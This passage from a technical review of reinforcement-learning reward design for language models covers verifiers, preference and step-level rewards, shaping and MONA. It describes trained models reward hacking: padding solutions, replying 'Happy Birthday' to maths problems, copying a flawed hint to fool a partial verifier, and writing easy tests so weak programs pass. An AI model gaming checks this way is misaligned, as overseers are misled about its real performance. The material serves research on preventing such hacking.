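HERO also had the highest averages with a weaker 8-billion-parameter model, where it led the better of the other two methods by 2.0 to 5.6 points. (The preference-only runs on hard and on mixed problems have identical scores on all four easy-to-check tests, which may be a copying error.)

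The preference model was AceMath-7B-RM, which was trained mainly on problems with checkable answers. Its score is therefore closer to a second estimate of correctness than to a user's approval. A model that measured charm or politeness might not produce the same gains.

A preference score is a useful addition to a verifier because verifiers often reject correct answers. On 750 answers to problems that are hard to check, the best rule-based verifier accepted no wrong answers but only 68.4% of the correct ones. Another accepted only 10.1% of the correct ones because it mishandled small differences in format. When such a verifier marks every answer in a group wrong, the answer with the highest preference score may well be right, and HERO ranks it first, whereas gating gives it no reward.

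This seems to account for much of HERO's benefit. When Tao and colleagues ranked only the wrong answers and gave every correct one the same reward, the average score on easy-to-check tests rose from 59.4 to 61.4, and the score on hard-to-check problems rose from 62.2 to 68.4. They found that ranking the wrong answers mattered more than ranking the correct ones.

HERO can also favor a policy that makes more errors if its answers earn more approval. Approval changes an answer's reward by at most 2b, so it can outweigh up to 10 points of average accuracy at b = 0.05 and up to 20 points at b = 0.1.

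### A small weight that normalisation cancels

The limits on α and b apply to average reward, but GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which can cancel the weight on approval.

Suppose all four answers in a group are wrong, their approval scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the designer adds approval to the verdict with a weight of 0.01. The rewards are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004. Their average is 0.0025 and their standard deviation 0.00112, so the advantages are

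−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34

A weight of 1 gives the same advantages, because both the differences and the standard deviation become 100 times larger. Training therefore pushes the model toward the best-liked wrong answer just as strongly with either weight. An extremely small weight would have less effect, because programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.

With gating, all four rewards are 0, so the advantages are also 0 and the model learns nothing from this group. HERO rescales the scores to −0.05, −0.017, 0.017 and 0.05, which GRPO turns into the same four advantages as before. On a problem the model never gets right, HERO therefore ranks the answers exactly as the preference score alone would.

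| Marks within the group | Plain sum | Gating | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | Favours the best-liked wrong answer | No update | Favours the best-liked wrong answer |
| All correct | Favours the best-liked correct answer | Favours the best-liked correct answer | Favours the best-liked correct answer |
| Some of each | May put a wrong answer on top | Puts every correct answer above every wrong one | Puts every correct answer above every wrong one |

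Tao and colleagues intended this. They point out that a verifier alone provides no learning signal when all answers get the same mark, and that HERO fills the gap. But they also show what can happen when the preference score is the only reward. On problems that are hard to check, the average preference score rose from below 5 to over 40 within 150 steps, while accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero. (The preference-only scores in their results table presumably come from before such a collapse.)

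They also tried a weighted sum of the verdict and the preference score. With three different weights, it scored 60.2 to 61.4 on HardVerify-Math, one of the hard-to-check tests, against 61.0 for the verifier alone and 73.2 for HERO. The weighted sum and HERO produce the same advantages when all answers in a group get the same mark, so HERO's lead must come from the mixed groups or from the extra weight it puts on some problems. Without that extra weight, HERO still scored 69.4.

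All the answers in a group often get the same mark. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time, 43% of its groups of eight answers are all correct, and that rises to 92% if it solves the problem 99% of the time. If it solves a problem 2% of the time, 85% of the groups are all wrong. Approval therefore has the most influence on problems that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

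*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) notes the cancellation in a similar design, which limits the bonus to 0.05 in either direction. That design uses the group's most common answer in place of a verified one, so when the most common answer is wrong, training also pushes the model toward the best-liked version of it.

Gating avoids the problem in groups where every answer is wrong, but not in groups where every answer is correct. In all-correct groups, the reward is 1 − α + α × style, and α cancels in the same way. This matters for the plain and polished ways of reasoning because an α below 0.065 was small enough to protect accuracy when the objective was average reward, but making α small has no effect in groups where it cancels.

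In a group of one plain and one polished solution, the polished one earns more whenever it is correct, which happens 90% of the time, because the style bonus puts it ahead of even a correct plain solution. The plain one earns more only when it is correct and the polished one is wrong, which happens 9.5% of the time. With two answers, the better one always has an advantage of 1 and the other −1, however small the difference in reward. The polished solution's average advantage is therefore 0.90 − 0.095 = 0.805 for any α above zero. Without a style bonus, the polished solution would earn more only when it is correct and the plain one is wrong, so its average advantage would be 0.045 − 0.095 = −0.05, and training would favour plain solutions.

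In groups of eight with four solutions of each kind, the average advantage of the polished way is −0.07 without the bonus. With the bonus, it is about 0.47 even when α is close to zero, so no positive α is small enough to protect accuracy in this example.

### Normalising each reward separately

One remedy is to change the order of the steps. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, normalise each reward within the group first and only then apply the weights and add them up:

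total advantage = w₁ × advantage for correctness + w₂ × advantage for approval

A final step rescales the totals across the whole batch of problems, so adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

The NVIDIA method was designed to fix a different fault of GRPO. Suppose GRPO compares two answers on two tests, and one answer fails both. GRPO adds the rewards and then normalises the sum, so the other answer gets the same advantage whether it passes one test or both. If each reward is normalised separately before they are added, passing both counts twice as much. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that adding rewards before normalisation discards information about the trade-offs between them. *Decomposer* (2026), which uses the NVIDIA method to train a model that turns music into programs, adds that a reward with a large spread can dominate the sum even if the others have substantial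 weights.

Separate normalisation also ensures that a small weight on approval has a small effect again. In the groups of two, the polished way has an average advantage of −0.05 for correctness and 0.805 for gated style, so the more accurate way is still favoured as long as style has less than about 6% of the weight of correctness. The four wrong answers still get unequal advantages if approval isn't gated, but at a weight of 0.05 these range from −0.07 to 0.07 instead of −1.34 to 1.34. However, normalisation still stretches even trivial differences in approval to the same size as large ones.

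Liu and colleagues tested the method with a limit on length in place of a person's approval. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens, which is much easier. In some runs, they gated the length reward, so that only correct answers could earn it. These are the results on AIME:

| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
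|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ungated length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Separate normalisation, ungated | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, gated | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Separate normalisation, gated | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the ungated reward, the model became less accurate than it had been before training, so the second reward did cause errors. Only gating combined with separate normalisation raised accuracy above its level before training. However, AIME has few problems, and on the larger MATH test all five accuracies were between 93.2% and 94.1%.

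Lowering the weight of the ungated length reward was a poor way to set priorities. When Liu and colleagues reduced the weight from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5 in GRPO training, the share of overlong answers on AIME changed by less than half a percentage point. It rose clearly only at 0.25. After they gated the reward, lowering its weight loosened the length limit more predictably.

Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would also keep a small weight small, because the advantages would then be plain differences in reward. Liu and colleagues tried this when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools in a set format. Without the division, the model used the correct format 0% of the time, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO and 81% with separate normalisation.

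### Using approval to choose the training examples

Approval can also be used to choose which answers the model learns from, without being added to the reward. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a model that scores each step of a mathematical solution. In one setting, the language model writes sixteen solutions and trains on eight. A verifier sorts the solutions into correct and wrong, and the solutions in each group are ranked by their average step score. The program keeps the best-scoring correct solutions and the worst-scoring wrong ones, in numbers as equal as possible. GRPO then trains the model on these solutions with the verifier's correctness marks as the only reward.

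Filtering is useful because flawed reasoning can still lead to a correct answer. When Claude checked 2,000 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it found flaws in 26% of those with a correct answer. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the correct solutions removed 66% of the flawed ones, while discarding half at random would have removed about 50%.

Ye and colleagues compared filtering with adding the step scores to the reward. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests.

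| Model | Verifier only | Step scores added to reward | Filter correct solutions only | Filter both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

Adding the scores made all three models worse than training on the verifier alone. The Qwen models learned to write long, repetitive solutions that raised the average step score.

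If all the answers in a group are correct, the filter still discards some, but the rest all have the same reward and therefore zero advantage. A model that always answers correctly therefore stops changing, whatever its style. Training can still stop at any policy that was optimal under the verifier, which isn't true with gating or HERO.

The filter can still affect accuracy before that point. If it covers both correct and wrong solutions, it discards the wrong ones with the highest step scores, so wrong solutions with convincing steps often go unpenalized. With the Llama model, this version did worse than the verifier alone. Ye and colleagues recommend filtering only the correct solutions when the step scores are less reliable. They also warn that the filter may remove valid but unusual solutions, and that generating extra solutions takes computing time. Their method still did better than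 ordinary GRPO when both were given equal computing time.

All these designs depend on the verifier. Tao and colleagues concede that a brittle verifier puts answers in the wrong group. They add that their preference model may be unreliable on problems unlike its training data and that HERO is sensitive to its settings. Accepting wrong answers is worse than rejecting correct ones, because approval then ranks the wrong answers among the correct ones. A model can learn to exploit such errors even without an approval reward. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the share of answers the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

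A designer who mainly wants to avoid groups without a learning signal does not need an approval reward. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) predicted how likely a model was to solve each problem and trained it mostly on those with a predicted chance near one half, where groups usually contain both correct and wrong answers. With the same number of generated tokens, this raised accuracy by 1.7 points for one small model and 0.8 for another. Ordinary GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of those results, so a gain of a few points over a verifier-only run may partly reflect a poorly tuned baseline.

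## Approval of individual reasoning steps

When Ye and colleagues added step scores to the reward, their Qwen models learned to write long, repetitive solutions. Such scores come from a *step-level reward model* (or process reward model), which rates each step of a solution given the steps before it. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues had people mark individual steps of mathematical solutions as correct or not to create the PRM800K training set. Human marking is expensive, so many researchers now use a program instead.

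Models that score each reasoning step are good at choosing among finished solutions. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained one on PRM800K and had it choose from 1,024 attempts at each problem in the MATH test. A single attempt was correct 42.4% of the time, the most common answer 57.4% and the model's choice 62.6%. Using step scores as rewards in training has worked less well, and DeepSeek listed it among its unsuccessful attempts when developing R1. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning adding up the scores of all the steps, whereas choosing a solution usually relies on its lowest step score.

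### Why padding pays

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, tested this kind of added reward directly. (They are a different group from Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who measured over-optimisation.) They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on mathematics problems. A verifier rewarded a correct final answer, and a step-level model added a score between 0 and 1 for every step. A program generated the training labels for the step-level model by having another language model try eight times to finish the solution from a given step. The step counted as correct if any attempt reached the right answer.

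A label of this kind shows whether the solution can still succeed. A sentence that restates the question passes because it does no damage, and it passes again if it is repeated. If the program adds up the scores, each harmless sentence can add as much reward as a real step. A solution only gets longer, so it never returns to an earlier state, but padding works like a positive circuit because it increases the reward without bringing the problem closer to being solved.

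In one example, the trained model had to find the tenth term of a sequence. It wrote short steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored above 0.9, and then single words and an emoji. These later steps scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but the scores were still positive, and the total reached 146. In the main experiments a correct answer earned 5, so six filler steps scoring 0.9 each would earn more.

Training with the verifier alone raised accuracy on MATH from 24.9% to 30.6%. With the step scores added, accuracy fell to 11.2% after the first pass through the training problems. Adding a model that rated only the whole solution gave the same 30.6% as the verifier alone, presumably because the model was estimating something the verifier already checked.

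### What the repairs pay for

Gao and colleagues tried two repairs, separately and together. *Clip* subtracts a threshold η from each score and cuts off anything above zero:

reward for a step = min(score − η, 0)

*Delta* pays the difference between neighbouring steps:

reward for a step = its own score − the next step's score

Under Delta, the last step scores zero and the step before it keeps its full score. Cheng and colleagues instead value a solution by its lowest step score.

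Suppose a model can solve a problem in three ways, all correct. The direct solution has three steps with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. The padded solution adds two filler steps with scores of 0.9 each. The clumsy one has three steps with scores of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7. Potential-based shaping would pay the change in the score at each step and return the score to zero at the end. If the bare question has a score of 0 and there is no discounting, it pays the direct solution

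0.9 − 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.9 = 0

and the padded one

0.9 − 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 + 0 − 0.9 = 0

The table compares this with the other rules.

| What the program pays | Direct | Padded | Clumsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every score | 2.6 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Clip, with a threshold of 0.85 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.40 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Lowest score | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Change in score | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Change in score, with a return to 0 at the end | 0 | 0 | 0 |

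Clip, Delta and using the lowest score all stop rewarding the filler. They still give more reward to the direct solution than to the clumsy one, although the verifier rates the two equally, so none of them is neutral. Leaving out the return to zero has the same result, because the last score then stays in the total.

Delta looks like potential-based shaping, but it subtracts in the opposite direction, and this affects which steps get credit. A learning algorithm normally evaluates a step by the rewards from that step onward. Gao and colleagues prove that under Delta these rewards add up to the step's own score. Under potential-based shaping they add up to the negative of the score of the text before the step, which the step can't change. Delta therefore resembles Knox and Stone's short-sighted agents.

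One more step still earns its own score under Delta, and finishing earns none, so there is some incentive to carry on. Clip removes it, because no step can then score above zero. That may be why the combination did best:

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Verifier only | 30.6% |
| Verifier and step scores (first pass only) | 11.2% |
| Verifier and Clip | 30.3% |
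| Verifier and Delta | 30.7% |
| Verifier, Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

On six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, the combination changed accuracy by −0.4 to +0.9 points compared with the verifier alone. The repairs prevented the collapse, but the repaired step scores added little to accuracy.

Clip also means that the step-level model can only reduce the reward. Each extra step is another chance to lose reward, so the model being trained can sometimes do better by giving up early, as with the pit in Knox and Stone's maze. The verifier's reward of 5 for a correct answer works against this incentive, at least on problems the model being trained has a fair chance of solving.

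### Judging a solution by its worst step

Cheng and colleagues found a failure that isn't caused by padding. Their step-level model gave high scores to steps that planned a solution and negative scores to mistakes in carrying it out. Suppose three planning steps score 0.8 each and two faulty calculating steps score −0.6 and −0.4. The credit for each step is as follows.

| Step | Score | Credit when scores add up | Credit by lowest score |
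|---|---|---|---|
| First planning step | 0.8 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| Second planning step | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Third planning step | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| First calculation | −0.6 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Second calculation | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

Adding up the scores encourages the first two planning steps and discourages the calculations, so the model learns to plan without solving anything. Under the other rule, every step up to the worst one gets the same negative credit, much as if a verifier had rejected the answer, and later steps get none.

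To build this into existing software, the researchers multiply each score by a weight and leave the adding in place:

weight of a step = e^(−score/T) / sum of e^(−score/T) over all steps

With a small T, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score, so the sum is close to the minimum. They used T = 0.1.

When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on the ordinary sum of its step scores, training collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, its average over five mathematics tests was about 30, compared with 39.5 before training. Using the minimum of the step scores instead raised the average to 48.3, the same as training with a verifier. (The paper prints 49.3, but its five scores average 48.3.) The runs that used step scores needed about 30% as many training steps as training with a verifier to reach a given accuracy on one of the tests.

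The best result, 53.3, came from adding a verifier's reward on a tenth of the problems. Nearly all of its lead came from one competition test, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. Two other models also scored higher with the mixture than with the verifier alone, by 2.7 and 3.8 points.

Using the lowest step score as the reward still favors planning without solving. In the example, a reply that stops after the three planning steps has a lowest score of 0.8, which beats any reply containing a calculation scored below 0.8. The optimal policy is still the wrong one, and the model only takes longer to reach it. In the run with step scores alone, the verifier's marks dropped sharply around training step 270 while the step scores kept rising. The model had begun to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The step-level model reads from left to right, so its rating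 of such a line couldn't reflect the fact that no solution followed. Cheng and colleagues report that every run without a verifier ended in reward hacking, and their benchmark scores come from the best version saved during training.

The model can also exploit the way a solution is divided into steps. The program started a new step at each blank line. In one variant, its method of comparing solutions penalised those with more steps, and the model stopped leaving blank lines, so its whole solution counted as a single step. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists too few steps, reasoning without solving and meaningless repetition among the common forms of reward hacking in this field.

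Repetition came back even when the reward combined the minimum step score with a verifier. A filler step can't raise a solution's lowest score, but it doesn't reduce that score either if the step itself scores well. In a run with the step scores doubled, some long, repetitive solutions happened to end in correct answers, and the verifier rewarded them. Training collapsed within five updates. Treating such solutions as wrong hardly helped, because the model switched to repeating itself in different words, which the repetition detector missed.

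### Dividing up a score and rewarding progress

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) divides a single preference score for the whole answer among its tokens. The shares are based on attention, the weights that determine how strongly a language model draws on each earlier token. If an answer scores 2 and its four tokens have shares of 10%, 50%, 30% and 10%, the tokens receive rewards of 0.2, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2.

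The shares add up to 1, so without discounting the answer still earns 2 in total. Padding the answer only divides that total into smaller pieces. Spreading the score this way therefore doesn't change which answer is best under the preference score, whether that answer is candid or flattering. As with Delta, assigning credit is more complicated. No further rewards follow the last token, so it gets credit for only 0.2, although it helped to determine the whole score of 2.

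Setlur and colleagues, in *Rewarding Progress* (2024), reward each reasoning step by the change it makes to the chance of success. They measure this chance as V, the share of attempts in which a separate model, called the prover, correctly finishes a partial solution. A step's reward is V after the step minus V before it.

Suppose the prover solves a problem 40% of the time from the bare question, 60% after the first step, still 60% after a filler step and 90% after the next. If the final answer is correct, V ends at 1, and the payments are

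0.2 + 0 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6

If the final answer is wrong, V ends at 0, the last reward is −0.9 and the total is −0.4. The total is the verifier's mark (1 or 0) minus 0.4, however many steps the solution has.

The potential of a finished solution isn't zero here, as the theorem requires, but this time the remainder is harmless because it equals the task reward. If the designer adds progress with weight α to the verifier's mark, the total becomes

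(1 + α) × mark − 0.4α

This ranks all policies in the same order as the mark alone. With a KL penalty, though, multiplying the reward by 1 + α has the same effect as dividing the penalty coefficient β by 1 + α.

The prover's values for unfinished solutions can be inaccurate because they cancel in the total reward. The prover still has to distinguish good steps from bad ones, because one that always succeeds or always fails gives every step before the last a reward of zero. If the value of the finished solution comes from a learned model instead of a verifier, however, that model's errors remain in the total and can change which answer scores highest.

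### Potentials from test answers and proof checkers

Running a prover many times from every step takes a lot of compute. *TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses two quick test answers instead. Its agent answers questions about images and can write code that crops or enlarges part of a picture. The agent must give one test answer immediately before it uses this tool and another once it has reasoned about the result. A correct test answer counts as 1, a wrong one as −1 and an unreadable one as 0. The reward for the tool call is the second value minus the first, so a call that turns a wrong answer into a right one earns 2.

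Feng and colleagues also trained an agent on the sum of the two values. Its reward for correct final answers rose fastest at first but ended below that of an agent trained on final answers alone. They explain that the model can write its conclusion early, so that it appears in both test answers. This raises the sum but leaves the difference at zero. On five tests, the agent trained on the difference averaged 72.0%, compared with 67.5% for the one trained on the sum.

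They describe the difference as potential-based shaping without discounting, and they restate the 1999 theorem with its proof. But they call it "a soundness argument" and say it is not a guarantee for the whole method. The test answers give only an approximation of a state's value, and the program normalises the differences within each group of answers, as GRPO does with rewards.

Another gap is that the program rewards the change across the tool call but not the change before it. An agent that is right before and after the call gets a reward of 0 for the call, while one that is wrong before and right after gets 2. Full shaping would also have penalized the second agent for entering the call with a wrong answer. The proof that early conclusions bring no gain covers changes that affect both test answers equally, but an agent can gain by making only the first answer worse.

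Normalising by group enlarges this incentive. Suppose all eight answers in a group end up correct and in the right format, but seven were already correct before the tool call and one became correct through it. The differences are seven zeros and a 2, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.66, so they normalise to −0.38 for each of the seven and 2.65 for the other one. All eight final answers earned the same reward, so these values are the only signal from the group, and they favour the answer that was wrong before the tool call.

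The weight on this signal was only 0.15, and the finished agent averaged 68.1% on twelve benchmarks, against 63.7% for the best comparable agent. Its answers also became shorter. The incentive therefore seems to have done no great harm in these runs, though the theorem doesn't rule out such harm.

In formal mathematics, a program can check each step. Kim and Yun (2026) trained models to write proofs for Lean, a proof checker, in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*. A Lean proof is a series of commands called tactics, and Lean reports which tactics contain errors. If the whole proof is valid, every tactic scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the faulty tactic and everything after it score −0.1. The training method subtracts the success rate of the group of proof attempts from these scores and applies the result to the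 first token of each tactic, alongside the usual credit for a valid proof.

They gave each model 64 attempts per problem on two sets of theorems, MiniF2F and ProofNet:

| Training | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| Whole proofs only | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| Tactics only | 56.8% | 17.9% |
| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% |

A confident tone doesn't affect Lean's checks, as it can a human rater's judgment, but a valid step can still be useless. In one failed proof, the model substituted nine pairs of numbers into an equation and then called a tactic that couldn't handle the problem. The earlier steps were all valid, so only the final call got the larger penalty.

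Kim and Yun explain their scores using an ideal potential, the probability that a partial proof will end as a valid proof. This probability rises as long as the proof contains no error and drops to zero at the first error. They call this potential a "normative model" and explicitly claim no guarantee of optimality, because they never calculate the probability.

They also show that the tactic scores of any single proof can be written as changes in a potential that ends at zero, but this doesn't help with invariance. To end at zero, a valid proof with three tactics needs a starting potential of −3, and one with ten tactics needs −10. A real potential would give both proofs the same starting value, because they start from the same theorem. If each proof could have its own potential, any reward would fit, as with MeRLa.

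If the program added these scores up, it would therefore give longer valid proofs a higher reward. The method avoids this by crediting each tactic with only its own score. When Kim and Yun also credited each tactic with all later scores, the MiniF2F result fell from 59.2% to 57.5%.

### How much invariance is left

The theorem applies most directly in a study of simulated robot arms. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, show a vision-language model two camera images and a description of the goal, such as an open drawer, and ask which image is closer to it. A preference model learns from these comparisons to give each image a score r. The potential is

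Φ = 0.9 × sigmoid(r)

in ordinary states and 0 in final ones. The robot earns 1 for reaching the goal, plus the discounted change in Φ.

The method meets all the conditions of the theorem, including the discount factor and the zero potential at the end. The program revises the potential as it receives new comparisons, which Devlin and Kudenko showed to be safe. Since Φ stays below 0.9, the reward for the step into the goal is still at least 0.1 after the deduction. An earlier method used such a preference model as the reward itself, so the model's mistakes could become part of the robot's goal. Here mistakes can only slow the learning, so Müller and Kudenko can use a small, inexpensive vision-language model that makes more of them. They report faster learning on two sets of robot tasks.

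Shaping could carry the same guarantee for a language model, but it would then do less than many designers want. The shaping rewards add up to the same total for every answer to a prompt, so they affect training only if the program credits them step by step. A step that starts from a partial solution with a potential of 0.6 then gets a credit of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 if the final answer is correct and −0.6 if it is wrong, so the potential serves as a baseline for judging the outcome. If the potential equals the model's chance of success, the average credit for a step is its advantage, the quantity to which MacGlashan and colleagues compared human feedback. Such shaping can make learning faster and steadier, but it can't teach the model to prefer a tidy solution to a clumsy one.

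Some designers might accept less than full invariance. In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) state the weakest condition for step rewards that never lead an optimal agent to a worse final outcome. At every point, each action that is best under the step rewards must also be best for the final outcome. The step rewards may break ties between equally good actions, so they can favor tidy solutions as long as this never prevents a correct answer. A score that depends only on the latest piece of evidence can violate the condition, because earlier evidence may have changed what the agent should do next.

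Checking the condition requires knowing the best actions, and a designer who knew those could train on them directly. Wu and colleagues could check it because they built a small task for which a program can calculate the optimal choice exactly. In the task, an agent chooses tools to identify a hidden target. Nobody can calculate the optimal choice this way for mathematics or programming.

Other designers give up the guarantee and watch the task reward. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write reward programs for grid worlds with tasks such as finding a key, opening a door and reaching a goal. They state that these rewards don't have the potential form and so lack the guarantee. A common fault, which they call reward flooding, was that the agent collected plenty of added reward without finishing the task. Their software tested each reward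 program in a short training run and warned of this fault when the average reward was above 0.5 but fewer than 20% of runs succeeded. The language model then revised its program.

On one of the key-and-door tasks, success rose from 2.3% without added rewards to 97.6% with revised ones. The warnings themselves may have contributed little to this gain, because when the language model received the same general advice about faults before its first attempt, revision made no statistically reliable difference in any of six comparisons. On a simpler task, crossing a room through a gap in a strip of lava, agents succeeded 64% of the time with no added reward, 38% with a reward program written in one attempt and 54% with a revised one. These results varied widely between runs.

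## Approval that is meant to change the best policy

A guarantee that approval preserves the task-optimal policy is useful only if the task reward is right. An outcome reward relies on a program to check the result, and that program may check only part of what the designer wants. For example, DeepSeek's reward for correct answers did not cover readability, so the company added a language reward and accepted slightly worse code. When the task reward has a gap like this, a designer may want approval to change the optimal policy.

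### A verifier that checks two digits out of twelve

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* contains a simple case. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or training on a verifier's verdicts.) Each prompt lists six digits and a table for replacing each one with a pair of digits, so the right answer has twelve digits. The verifier checks only the last two. The prompt also includes a hint that ends in the right two digits but contains a mistake earlier, so a model that copies the hint always passes with a wrong answer.

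Always solving the problem and always copying the hint earn the full reward, so both are optimal under this verifier. Potential-based shaping would leave both optimal. Solving the problem can become the better policy only if the added reward favours some accepted answers over others.

In this experiment, mentioned earlier, correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2% while acceptance rose. The small Qwen model had learned to copy. At the start of training, another 39.1% of its answers were wrong but accepted. If training had only removed the rejected answers and kept the relative odds of the accepted ones, as in the formula for the KL-penalised optimum, correctness would have risen to about 44%.

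Write p for the share of answers the verifier accepts and q for the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, correctness is p × (1 − q). Suppose p rises from 0.8 to 0.9 while q rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The reward has gone up, but correctness has dropped from 0.40 to 0.36. In general, correctness falls whenever

p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p)

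The share of errors can grow even though the verifier rewards them no more than correct answers, because the same network parameters produce all the answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* identifies two causes. Accepted errors influence each update in proportion to how common they are, so they can reinforce their own growth. Also, a change in the parameters that favours correct answers over rejected ones may favour accepted errors even more. (This second effect can also work the other way and protect correct answers.)

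Nobody can discover the problem from the training record of prompts, answers and verdicts alone. If the designer had cared only about the last two digits, training would have produced the same record, and every accepted answer would have been fine. An alarm calculated from the record would therefore go off equally often whether or not the problem existed.

The missing information has to come from outside, for example from audits that check whether an accepted answer is correct. In the experiment, a program labeled the audited answers as correct or incorrect, and training pushed the model away from the errors this exposed. Auditing every accepted answer raised correctness to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them, about 72 answers per run, raised it to 95.2%. With the audits, copying no longer earns as much reward as solving, so the optimal policy has changed, as the designer wanted.

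### Approval in place of later rewards

An audit helps only if the auditor can recognise a wrong answer. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a method from Google DeepMind for cases in which nobody can. It addresses *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high return from an unwanted plan that needs at least two steps to work. For example, an early step might make a later check easier to pass.

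MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent chooses the action a in state s that maximises

r(s, a) + expected value of (γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the later rewards. Under MONA it maximises

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where A is the approval of an overseer, who may be a person or a model. The overseer judges how much the action will help with the rest of the task, but must do so without observing what happens next. The agent is as short-sighted as Knox and Stone's TAMER agents, and any planning comes from the overseer.

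Suppose an agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program and earns a reward for the share of tests it passes. The overseer gives thorough tests 0.9 and easy tests 0.8. The agent's program would pass 60% of the thorough tests and all of the easy ones. Without discounting, the totals for the test-writing step are

| Tests | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 | 0.9 |
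| Easy | 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8 | 0.8 |

Ordinary training favours easy tests because they raise the later reward. MONA gives the test-writing step no credit for that reward, so the agent gains nothing by making its later job easier. The overseer only has to find thorough tests slightly better, and doesn't need to suspect that the agent would write easy tests on purpose.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this with a causal diagram. When a MONA agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to influence the reward and approval for that action, but not any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all of them.

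### Why the method is not policy-invariant

Under the ordinary objective, the best policy is to write easy tests. MONA has to change which policy is best to prevent this hack.

Potential-based shaping can also lead a short-sighted agent away from the optimal policy. The 1999 theorem relies on later shaping rewards to cancel earlier ones, but this agent ignores later rewards. In the three-cell example, suppose someone mistakenly gives cell 1 a potential of 10, while cell 2 stays at 3, cell 3 at 6 and the goal at 0. From cell 2, a step back earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6, and a step forward earns 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4. An agent that looks only one step ahead therefore turns back. An agent with γ = 0.9 still walks to the goal, because the discounted shaping rewards total −3 on either route.

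This kind of approval gives the overseer far more control over the agent's policy than a shaping term would. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds a task-optimal policy if the approval equals the expected value of the next state under an optimal policy.

But if the task reward is faulty, approval calculated from it has the same fault. In the example with the tests, an overseer who calculated approval this way would add 1.0 for easy tests and 0.6 for thorough ones, because those are the rewards they will earn later. MONA therefore needs an overseer who values future outcomes differently from how the task reward scores them.

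The overseer's policy does not have to be optimal. If the approval comes from the value of an expert's policy, the MONA agent earns at least as much task reward as the expert. Suppose the expert is the agent from the three-cell example that turns back half the time in cell 2. An agent that copied it would earn 7.6 from that cell, whereas the MONA agent always steps forward and earns 9.

### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

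Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In the two that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether a later reward could influence the training of an earlier step.

In one setting, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a solution. Another model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that almost any program could pass, and then programs that did little more than pass them. It got a higher measured reward than the MONA model, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model sometimes did the same thing during training but did not learn to keep doing it.

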